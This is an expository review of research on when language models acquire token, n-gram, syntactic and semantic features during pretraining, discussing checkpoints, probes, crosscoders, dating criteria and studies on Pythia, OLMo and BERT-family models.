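# The order in which language models learn token, syntactic and semantic features during pretraining

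## What is being ordered, and how a feature is dated

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it only to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text in a very large body of ordinary writing. They don't give it a grammar or a dictionary, but by the end of pretraining it has internal states that distinguish one word from another, a plural subject from a singular one, and a passage about weather from one about law. Researchers who study pretraining want to know in what order these distinctions appear.

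In the common account, language models learn single words and short word sequences first, then grammatical structure, and finally meaning that does not depend on particular words. There is evidence for this order, but testing it requires a careful definition of "first".

Tokens are pieces of text, either whole words or parts of rarer words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which a typical tokeniser might split into three tokens. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. A unigram model predicts each token from its frequency alone, so it gives "the" a high probability everywhere. A bigram model predicts from the preceding token, so it gives "York" a high probability after "New".

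Each layer of the network represents each input token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that responds to one describable property of the text. In the sentence "The cats near the door were sleeping", a token-level feature might be active only on the token "cats", as it would be whatever the text was about. A syntactic feature for plural subjects would also be active on "cats" here, and on "keys" in "The keys were lost", but not on "cats" in "The door near the cats was open", where "cats" is not the subject. A feature of lexical semantics, the meaning of single words, might cover "cats", "dogs" and "horses". An abstract semantic feature would respond to the situation of animals asleep by an entrance, so it would also be active on "Two kittens had dozed off beside the gate" and on a Japanese translation of either sentence.

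Researchers define "meaning" differently. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, call a feature token-level if it is active only on "cat", and concept-level if it is active on both "cat" and the Japanese word for cat, or on both "cat" and "dog". Their concept level includes both lexical semantics and something more abstract. Two studies of "semantics" can give different dates without contradicting each other if one measures how similar single words are and the other measures the content of whole sentences.

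### Checkpoints, steps and tokens

To determine the order in which a model learns features, researchers need copies of it from many points in training. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm measures the error and updates the weights once. Researchers can measure training progress by the number of steps or the number of tokens processed so far, but the number of tokens per step differs between models.

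Much of the work on this subject uses Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI designed for studies of training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all train on the same English text in the same order. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. A model has therefore trained on about 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000 and about 300 billion by the end of the run, at step 143,000.

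*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) rounds a Pythia step to 2 million tokens, which puts the final checkpoint at 286 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) use the same figure for that checkpoint in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Their labels of 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens likewise correspond to steps 64, 512 and 2,000.

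Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. This is dense by the standards of the field, but the checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the features that training produces in two Pythia models begin to form around step 1,000. A feature that starts at step 600 and one that starts at step 950 could both first appear at the step-1,000 checkpoint, so the public checkpoints would not show which started earlier.

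The results of a single training run also depend on chance, because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated the training of the smaller Pythia models to give ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all with checkpoints at the same 154 steps.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models offer much longer runs. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained their models on at least 2 trillion tokens, in steps of about 4 million tokens, and released hundreds of checkpoints. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released thousands for the next generation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times the length of a Pythia run, and all the intermediate checkpoints are again public.

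For the question of order, the spacing of checkpoints near the start of training matters more than how far into training they extend. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a special early series from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with 37 checkpoints a thousand steps apart, ending at about 76 billion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers nine models from several families, with a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing may well suit the tasks it studies, but it is equivalent to about 9,500 Pythia steps, so the whole period in which Ge and colleagues saw most features begin would fit between two consecutive checkpoints.

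Pythia and OLMo are next-token models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Older work mostly used masked models, especially Google's BERT, which receive a text with some tokens blanked out and fill the blanks using the words on both sides. In "The cats near the door were sleeping", a next-token model has to predict "were" from "The cats near the door", while a masked model can also use "sleeping".

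In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. Each training step covers 256 sequences of 512 tokens, a sixteenth of the text in a Pythia step. The first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 20,000, or 2.6 billion tokens, which by token count is later than the point where features start to form in Pythia. Token counts are only roughly comparable, however, because a next-token model makes a prediction at every position, while a MultiBERT predicts at most 80 tokens in a sequence of 512. Over 2.6 billion tokens, it makes at most about 410 million predictions.

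| Series | Tokens per step | Tokens at step 1,000 | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2,097,152 | 2.1 billion | 154 per model, eleven of them before step 1,000 |
| OLMo, first generation | about 4 million | about 4 billion | hundreds |
| OLMo 2 1B, early series | about 2.1 million | about 2.1 billion | 37, up to step 36,000 |
| MultiBERTs | 131,072 | 0.13 billion | 28 for each of five runs, from step 20,000 |

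"Step 1,000" in one paper and "step 1,000" in another can thus be a factor of thirty apart in text.

### Present, in use, or visible in the output

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on grammar in transformers, a type of network that includes all the models above. It divides the methods into behavioural, probing and mechanistic.

Behavioural tests use only the model's output. They usually compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, an English benchmark, consists of such pairs. A model can sometimes pass without using grammar. It could prefer "The cats were" to "The cats was" only because "cats were" is the more common word pair, which a bigram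 table would also capture. The same shortcut would favour "was" after "The cats near the door", because the adjacent noun is singular.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For example, the researcher collects the activations for many nouns, labels each noun as singular or plural, trains the classifier on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the classifier can tell from the activations whether a noun is singular or plural, but the classifier may have learned this distinction itself during its own training. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a probe with an ordinary training objective can map even random representations to the correct labels, and they add a penalty that keeps their probes simple. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares each of its probes with one trained on the untrained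 network's activations, one trained on only the prompt's tokens, and one trained on random numbers.

Before training, each token already has its own random list of numbers, so a probe can identify the token at step 0. Ge and colleagues similarly found that most features in the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M exist from initialisation, and they connect this with the single-token features that early layers tend to hold. Some token-level features therefore do come first, as the common account holds, but only because they were present before training.

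Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Inaba and colleagues, for instance, rebuild lists of 2,048 numbers from 32 directions out of 32,768. Each direction is a candidate feature, which a person or another model names afterwards from the texts on which it is most active.

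Each SAE has its own dictionary, so entry 9 at one checkpoint does not correspond to entry 9 at the next. Bayazit and colleagues note that this rules out direct comparison. Like Ge and colleagues, they instead use a crosscoder, an SAE with one set of features shared across several checkpoints and a separate decoder for each checkpoint. A feature then keeps its identity through training, while its direction can change in angle or length. The length at a given checkpoint, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the feature is present there. The training objective pushes this norm towards zero wherever the feature is not needed.

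None of these instruments settles everything at once, because there are three separate things to ask about, say, number agreement after "The keys to the cabinet":

- Is the information present? A probe answers this if it can read "plural" from the activations, and an SAE or crosscoder answers it if some feature in the dictionary tracks plural subjects.
- Does the model use it? To find out, one has to intervene, for example by setting the plural feature to zero and seeing whether the preference for "are" weakens.
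- Does the output show it? Here one simply compares the probabilities of "are" and "is".

To test whether a model uses a feature, Bayazit and colleagues take the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and measure how much this difference rises when the feature is removed. They call the rise the feature's indirect effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that the right verb is "are", and that "are" has probability 0.6 and "is" 0.3 with the feature, while both have 0.4 without it. The difference rises from −0.69 to 0, so the indirect effect is 0.69 and the feature was helping the model favor the right verb. For crosscoder features, they estimate the indirect effect from gradients. Interventions remain uncommon, and Graichen and colleagues found them in 19% of the studies they reviewed. They stress that a model does not necessarily rely on information that a probe can decode.

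Two tests for a feature can disagree at the same checkpoint. He et al. examine Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000, after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The model's own readout, the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token, scores "is" above "are". The readout from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" higher. They call information *available* when a probe can decode it from the hidden state, and *natively expressed* when the model's own readout scores the right answer higher. Behavioural tests date only native expression.

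### Onset, peak and plateau

Even after choosing a question and an instrument, there are several ways to date a feature from the curve of its strength against training steps. The date can be the step where the curve first rises (the onset), where it is highest (the peak), or where it stops changing (the plateau).

Dating features by onset or by plateau can reverse their order. In an invented example, feature A starts at step 1,000 of a Pythia run and reaches 90% of its final strength at step 40,000, while feature B starts at step 2,000 and reaches 90% at step 8,000. A comes first by 2.1 billion tokens if features are dated by onset, but B comes first by 67 billion if they are dated by plateau and 90% counts as the plateau.

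The onset is also less solid than it looks, because real curves are noisy and a researcher needs some threshold above which a feature counts as present. Ge and colleagues, when they measure how long features last, count a feature as alive where its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Apply a threshold of 30% of final strength to the invented pair, and assume that both curves climb in a straight line up to the 90% mark:

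| Criterion | Feature A | Feature B | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rise | step 1,000 | step 2,000 | A |
| Passes 30% of final strength | step 14,000 | step 4,000 | B |
| Reaches 90% of final strength | step 40,000 | step 8,000 | B |

With these numbers, B comes first at any threshold above about 3%, and A leads only below that, where measurement is least reliable.

Dating a feature by its peak avoids the need for a threshold, but if the feature climbs and then stays level for 100,000 steps, small fluctuations determine where on the level stretch the peak falls. The peak is a better date for features that rise and then fade, for which the 90% rule is misleading. A feature that reaches full strength at step 2,000 and declines to half of it by the end passes 90% of its *final* strength on the way up, before most of its changes have happened. A feature that exists from initialisation has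 no onset to find.

The published studies date features by different criteria. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses onsets, the checkpoints at which probes begin to succeed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares peaks in Pythia-6.9B and finds that the part of the activations explained by syntax peaks much earlier than the part explained by meaning. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) dates similarity in word meaning by when the measure settles near its final value, which happens within 10,000 steps. For grammatical categories it emphasises an early peak instead, so its two dates mark different kinds of event.

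Ge and colleagues report both onsets and peaks for the same features. Most of the features that emerge in training begin around step 1,000, so onset hardly separates them, apart from a minority that appear only late. The peaks are spread over the rest of training, so any order among most of these features is an order of peaks. "Abstract features come later" would then mean that they take longer to reach full strength, which is a weaker claim than that the network starts learning them later.

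Applied to whole classes of features, "syntax before meaning" could mean that the first syntactic feature is learned before the first semantic one, that the typical syntactic feature is learned before the typical semantic one, or that every syntactic feature is learned before any semantic one. The third claim is far stronger than the other two, and a single semantic feature learned before the last syntactic one would refute it. The second can be true even if many semantic features are learned before most of the syntactic ones.

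## From word frequency to longer contexts: predictions at 1,400 checkpoints

The first stage of the common account is the easiest to check, because researchers can build n-gram models from counts of words and word sequences in the training text, then compare their predictions with a network's at each checkpoint. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen did this for 1,418 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They found that every network's predictions came closest first to word frequencies, then to those based on word pairs, and then to those based on longer sequences. They also tracked a crude measure of meaning and found that it influenced predictions from early in training.

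### Closeness to an n-gram model

In an invented example, only four words can follow "The settlers left the coast and built a new". In the training text, "the" occurs 400 times, "city" 200 times, and "new" and "york" (ignoring capitals) 100 times each. A unigram model calculates each word's probability by dividing its count by the total of 800. A bigram model uses only the words that followed "new", which were "york" 75 times and "city" 25 times. The table compares both models with a network's predictions, also invented, at three checkpoints.

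| | the | city | new | york | Divergence from unigram | Divergence from bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | | |
| Bigram model | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | | |
| Network, early | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| Network, middle | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| Network, late | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.83 | 2.28 |

The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an n-gram model q and a network p, it is the sum over all words w of q(w) · log₂(q(w)/p(w)). It is zero when q and p are identical. For the early network and the bigram model, "city" contributes 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0 and "york" contributes 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.15) = 1.74 bits.

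The early network predicts words almost entirely by how often they occur. The middle network is closest to the bigram model, so it favours "york", which is a poor guess here. The late network takes "settlers" and "built" into account, which moves its predictions away from both the word-frequency and bigram models. When researchers average the divergence from an n-gram model over many contexts, the network most resembles that model at the point in training where the divergence dips.

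Michaelov and colleagues use a simpler measure that needs only the probability of the word that came next. If that word is "city", the late network contributes log 0.88 and the bigram model log 0.25. The researchers compute the correlation between the two models' log-probabilities over tens of thousands of sentences. Correlation ignores overall level and spread, so a network whose log-probabilities were all half the unigram model's plus a constant would correlate with it perfectly, although the divergence between them would not be zero.

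### Word learning and forgetting

The progression was already visible in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021). Chang and Bergen trained two transformers, a GPT-2 and a BERT, and two LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence. At about 200 points in training, they measured the surprisal of 611 words from a questionnaire on children's early vocabulary. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the network gives it. They counted a word as learned at the step where its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum. For "for" in one LSTM, chance is 14.9 bits and the minimum is 4.4, so the halfway mark is 9.65.

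Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variance in when the networks learned each word, compared with about 1% for children. The networks learned "a", "and" and "the" among the first words and "giraffe", "crayon" and "zebra" among the last. More tellingly, the surprisal of "lollipop" rose towards its unigram value early in training, because an untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, which is too high for a rare word. This rise is hard to explain unless the network goes through a stage in which it predicts from frequency.

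Chang and Bergen confirmed this by measuring how far the networks' predictions diverged from those of n-gram models. In all four networks, the divergence from the unigram model fell and then rose, and the divergence from the bigram model reached its minimum later. Part of the fall in bigram divergence comes from learning word frequency, because the two n-gram models resemble each other and a network that approaches one also approaches the other. But the bigram divergence kept falling after the unigram divergence had started to rise, which frequency learning can't explain. Reading in sequence might explain this in the LSTMs, but not in GPT-2 and BERT. They represent a token's position by numbers that start out random, so nothing in their design favours the neighbouring word.

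Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens, each in its own context. The models' surprisals correlated most with those of the unigram model around step 1,000, then with those of the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order. The stages are also visible in the text the models generated. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a period. By step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly produced coherent sentences.

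Surprisal curves for single tokens also went back up. Chang and colleagues call this forgetting, and measure it by adding up all the rises along a smoothed curve. It was more common for tokens to which a 5-gram model assigns low probability. The five runs tended to forget the same tokens, so the random order of the training text can't be the main cause. The network may still be improving overall when this happens. For example, if it stops predicting "the" everywhere, its predictions get worse where "the" was unlikely but correct.

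Forgetting also produces misleadingly early dates of learning. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens with very low 5-gram probabilities and very early dates of learning. For 89% of them, surprisal was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially, and 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. If a token's lowest surprisal is barely below chance, its curve passes the halfway point between the two almost at once, so the token counts as learned early although the model never learned it.

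### Three predictors, many networks

Chang and colleagues' runs all had the same design and size. Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion weights, including the repeated runs at the five smallest sizes, and public checkpoints of GPT-2 models in two sizes. They also trained 18 networks, six for each of three designs: the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text, as an LSTM does. For a given seed, all three designs were trained on the same text at each step.

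The networks had to predict 117,473 English words, 77,999 for the main analysis and the rest to validate it. Each word came from a different web sentence that does not occur in the training data, with at least four words before it. Michaelov and colleagues recorded three properties of each word:

- Its frequency in the training text, as a unigram log-probability.
- Its log-probability under longer n-gram models, up to 5-grams. If the training text contains the full five-word sequence, the estimate is the count of that sequence divided by the count of its first four words. If it doesn't, they drop the earliest word and try again, multiplying by 0.4 for every word dropped.
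- Its semantic similarity to the context. A separate program, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the word's list and an average of the lists for all the preceding words. The average either counts these words equally or gives the later ones more weight, which made little difference to the results.

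The simple correlations repeated the earlier result for every design, peaking first for unigrams and then for progressively longer n-grams. As correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, most sharply in the largest networks.

These correlations can't separate the three influences, because the predictors are themselves correlated. One version of the similarity measure, with fastText lists computed from the Common Crawl web archive, correlates with unigram log-probability at 0.67 to 0.69. A version computed from Wikipedia correlates with it at only about 0.35. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

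network log-probability ≈ a · (unigram log-probability) + b · (5-gram log-probability) + c · (semantic similarity)

They rescaled every variable to the same mean and spread, so the three weights are comparable. If a is 0.5, a word one standard deviation more frequent than average gets a log-probability half a standard deviation higher, provided the other two properties are equal. The weights went through three phases in all the networks.

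| Phase | Unigram weight (a) | 5-gram weight (b) | Similarity weight (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises steeply from about zero to its peak | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises steeply | Dips briefly with the Wikipedia version, less or not at all with Common Crawl |
| 3 | Levels off above zero | Levels off | Remains positive |

At the end of phase 1, the three predictors explain between 86 and 98% of the variance, depending on the network. The paper's headline figure of up to 98% comes from this point, when the networks have learned little beyond how common each word is. The fit then drops sharply before it levels off, though it stays above 50% even in the largest networks. During phase 3, the fit falls most for the largest Pythia models, which already score better on benchmarks than the small ones. This suggests that they have begun to use information that none of the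 three predictors captures. The unigram weight never returns to zero, and finished networks still give common words more probability than the 5-gram model would justify.

The order of the phases is much more stable than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 enters them later than the smaller one. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps doesn't remove the differences in timing. The networks outside the Pythia family process a quarter as many tokens per step as the Pythia models and generally reach each phase in fewer steps, so they reach it after less than a quarter as much text.

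The comparison between designs also covers only early training. The 18 purpose-trained networks stopped at step 4,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the same amount of text a Pythia model has seen by step 1,000. From step 80 onwards, Mamba, RWKV and the transformer behaved almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93 between any two of them. The experiment did not test whether they remain this similar over the remaining 99% of a Pythia-length run.

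### Why short sequences might come first

One explanation is the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that networks exploit simple statistics of their training data before complicated ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed it for neural networks in general. For images, the simplest statistic is the average value of each pixel (the first moment). Next come the covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together (second moments), and then relations among three or more pixels (higher moments).

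Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They represented each token as a row of zeros with a one in that token's entry. The average of the "new" entry at a given position in the text is then the probability of "new" there. The product of the "new" entry at one position and the "york" entry at the next is one when both words occur and zero otherwise, so its average is the probability of the pair. In general, a statistic about n tokens is a moment of order n, and going from unigrams to bigrams corresponds to going from pixel averages to covariances.

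They also gave a reason to expect this learning order. A network's average error can be expanded as a sum in which each term is a moment of the data, multiplied by a derivative of the error and divided by a factorial that grows with the order of the moment. In an untrained network, the factorials make the high-order terms tiny, so changing the low-order terms reduces the error fastest. This argument is not a proof, because it assumes that the derivatives are well behaved at the start and that training raises the higher-order terms roughly in sequence.

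A network that uses only low-order statistics should mistake an image of one class for another when the image's low-order statistics are edited to match the other class. It should also be just as accurate when all higher-order statistics are removed. Belrose and colleagues tested both predictions in image classifiers. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose averages and covariances they had been given, compared with 10% expected by chance.

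For language, they tested only the second prediction. They generated text from a unigram model and a bigram model, then measured how well Pythia predicted it at each checkpoint. This text has the right low-order statistics and is otherwise as random as possible. A network that has learned only word frequencies should predict unigram text as well as possible, while one whose predictions rely on grammar should do worse, because unigram text has no grammar.

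Pythia's error on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. After that it fell again, which the bias does not predict. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the network picks up a text's patterns from its earlier tokens. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the error on bigram text began to shrink over the course of a sequence only after step 8,000, as it would if the network were using earlier tokens to detect that the text is incoherent. Different seeds gave nearly the same curves. On text from 3-gram and 4-gram models, though, the error levelled off and never rose, so the pattern of learning a statistic and then abandoning it holds only for unigrams and bigrams.

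This comparison again depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The low points correspond to 134 to 537 million tokens, whereas Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 was closest to the unigram model at about 33 million tokens, although it had already trained for 1,000 steps.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in image generators, so it is not specific to language. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training, raises the possibility that the bias is towards frequency rather than simplicity, with networks learning whatever patterns are most frequent and natural data happening to contain many simple ones. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in text, because "new york" can never occur more often than "york". One could compare a very common five-word phrase, such as "at the end of the", with a rare word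 pair. A network should learn the pair first if the bias is towards short sequences, and the phrase first if it is towards frequent ones. The most convincing test would be to change the training text itself, but researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because of the cost, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. So far, the suggestion by Michaelov and colleagues that next-word predictors may be unable to avoid the n-gram stages rests only on networks trained on ordinary text.

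### What matching predictions leave open

An n-gram model is a table of counts, but a network can match its predictions without containing anything like that table. Chang and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different internal strategies. Word-pair counts can produce the right answer in a test of grammar, and knowledge of grammar can likewise produce the predictions of a 5-gram table, since people usually write "are" after "these old keys". The 5-gram weight may therefore rise in phase 2 partly because the network is learning grammar. None of the regression's three predictors is syntactic, so it can't be used to check this or to test whether networks learn n-grams before syntax. Results from Michaelov and colleagues hint at that order, since scores on their five benchmarks, which include BLiMP, mostly rise after the networks have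 learned 5-grams.

Evidence for n-gram features has to come from inside the network. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) isolated sets of weights that are necessary and sufficient for a transformer's bigram predictions. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that a single direction encodes the unigram distribution in fully trained models from four families. In Pythia, this direction is absent before training and present within a few thousand steps, but that range is too wide to show whether it forms during phase 1 or later.

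Probe results need more careful interpretation, because a probe could predict bigram log-probabilities fairly well from word frequency alone. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) therefore splits a bigram log-probability into the word's own log-frequency and a remainder, the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the preceding word changes the word's probability. In the invented text above, the log-probability of "york" after "new" is log₂ 0.75 = −0.42, of which −3 comes from the frequency of "york" and +2.58 from the effect of "new". In the two models studied, unigram log-probability was the easiest target to decode, and the remainders were much harder to decode than the full conditional probabilities.

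### Meaning in the first phase

The similarity weight rises in phase 1, together with the unigram weight and before the 5-gram weight. Michaelov and colleagues date the first correlation with similarity to just after the first 10 to 100 steps. On this measure, meaning does not come last, because whether a word fits the general subject of a sentence affects the predictions before the sequence of the four preceding words does.

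However, the measure covers only the meanings of single words. It averages the context without regard to grammar, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" differ at most in how much weight "dog" and "cat" get. It would score "hospital" highly in a sentence about doctors and nurses, but it could not show whether the network represents who treated whom. The early appearance of this kind of similarity contradicts "meaning last" only if meaning includes lexical semantics, rather than just abstract semantic features.

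The early date is also uncertain. At the end of phase 1, the networks' predictions are close to word frequencies, and similarity to the context could not affect predictions based purely on frequency. Either the networks already use context a little, or the similarity measure reflects something about the words alone, such as an effect of frequency that a linear regression misses. The similarity weight also rises with the Wikipedia version of the measure, which is much less tied to frequency, and this favours the first explanation. Pairing each word with the context of a different sentence and refitting the regression would test this directly. If the similarity weight still rose in phase 1, the rise would have nothing to do with context.

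## Probes on RoBERTa, ALBERT and BERT checkpoints: syntax first, or everything together?

Between 2018 and 2023, five groups of researchers looked for grammar and meaning inside networks, mostly by training probes on checkpoints of masked models. Some found that the networks learned syntax first, while others found that syntax and semantics developed together. This work is now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and none was a transformer that predicts the next token. The reasons the groups disagreed still matter, because most of them apply to any method of determining when a network learns a feature.

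The invented sentence "Maria gave the dog a bone because it was hungry" illustrates most of the tasks. A part-of-speech probe has to label "gave" as a verb, a constituent probe has to label "a bone" as a noun phrase, and a dependency probe has to link "dog" to "gave". Researchers treat these three tasks as syntactic. They usually treat three others as semantic: named entity recognition (labelling "Maria" as a person), semantic role labelling (identifying Maria as the giver and the dog as the recipient) and coreference (linking "it" to "the dog").

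### Four studies with conflicting answers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM for 50 passes over about 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They first tried ordinary probes, but their accuracy hardly changed during training, although the language model was clearly improving. They then trained small networks to predict a tag for the next word and, at the end of every pass, measured how strongly the language model's activations correlated with those of each tagger. The tags were parts of speech, word-level semantic categories, and topics, where a word's topic was whichever of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from.

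Among the tags, parts of speech had the highest correlation in the recurrent layers. Topic had the lowest correlation and took longest to stabilise. For much of training, its correlation was below that of a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the network learns parts of speech early and continues to learn topic later. They first measured the network after a full pass through the text, so they could not see what happened in the first 227 million tokens.

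Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, concluded that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop simultaneously in ALBERT, a version of BERT with only 12 million weights, shared across its layers. They trained it for a million steps and used linear probes for four tasks. Scores for parts of speech and constituents rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Scores for coreference and semantic roles followed similar curves, though those for semantic roles peaked at around step 150,000 and then declined slightly. They saw similar trends in BERT and in ELECTRA, a related model that learns to detect replaced words.

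They did find an order among types of words. When they tested whether ALBERT's output still identified each input word, it did so first for function words such as determiners and prepositions, then for verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. This order roughly follows how common the words are, but frequency did not explain all of it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, tested 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 125 million weights. They used linear probes for linguistic tasks, the minimal pairs in BLiMP, and questions about facts and common sense, such as what you can use to bathe a dog. For each test, they recorded when the score reached 97% of its best value. Scores on the linear probes reached that level after 20% of training (200,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens), BLiMP scores after 36%, and scores on most of the tests of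 facts and common sense after more than half. The order was the same when they trained RoBERTa only on Wikipedia, only on news or only on stories.

But Liu and colleagues' linear probes included named entities, which RoBERTa learned about as quickly as parts of speech. They found that RoBERTa learns about language before it learns about the world, not that it learns syntax before semantics. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) did find a difference in timing between syntax and semantics in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. They trained a RoBERTa on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. Probes for parts of speech, constituents and dependency trees came close to their best scores after 30 to 60 passes through the data, while scores for named entities and semantic roles continued to improve.

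### Five BERT runs from the first step

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, had the most detailed data on early training. They started with the MultiBERTs, but found that scores on many tasks were already close to final at the first public checkpoint, step 20,000. They therefore retrained the five runs from their original starting weights and saved 29 earlier checkpoints for each. Including the public checkpoints, they had 290 networks, and they trained a probe for each of nine tasks on every network, 2,610 probes in total.

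Their probes measure codelength as well as accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose that two people both have a network's activations, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can train a probe, send it, and then send whatever information the receiver still needs to recover the labels. The total cost is

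L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ)

where x is a list of activations and y its label. The first term is the cost of the labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, that label costs one bit, and if it gives it 1/8, the label costs three. The second term is the cost of the probe itself. It measures how far the distribution of the probe's weights after training, β, is from a prior γ that favours weights near zero. A complicated probe therefore costs more, even if it is just as accurate.

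Measuring codelength as well as accuracy makes a large difference in practice. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs. With real part-of-speech labels, accuracy was 97.5% and codelength was 85 kilobits. When they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, accuracy was still 91.9%, but codelength rose to 470 kilobits.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the probes geometrically. A linear probe has one direction for each label, and these directions span a subspace of the activation space. To compare two subspaces, the researchers find a set of perpendicular unit directions that spans each one, write the two sets as matrices Q_A and Q_B, and calculate the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. The arccosines of these values are the angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction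 in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, and the wall's vertical direction is perpendicular to the floor, so their angles are 0° and 90°. The method can compare one task at two checkpoints or two tasks at the same checkpoint.

Scores on most tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but levelled off at different times. The scores in the table are macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

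| Task | Development of the score |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Word-level semantic tags | Similar, with more variation between runs |
| Dependencies, coreference | Most of the gain by step 10,000, then a slow rise until about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | Slow rise that continues after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | Early rise, then a small second one after step 100,000 |
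| Question answering | Mostly near the 50% expected from guessing |

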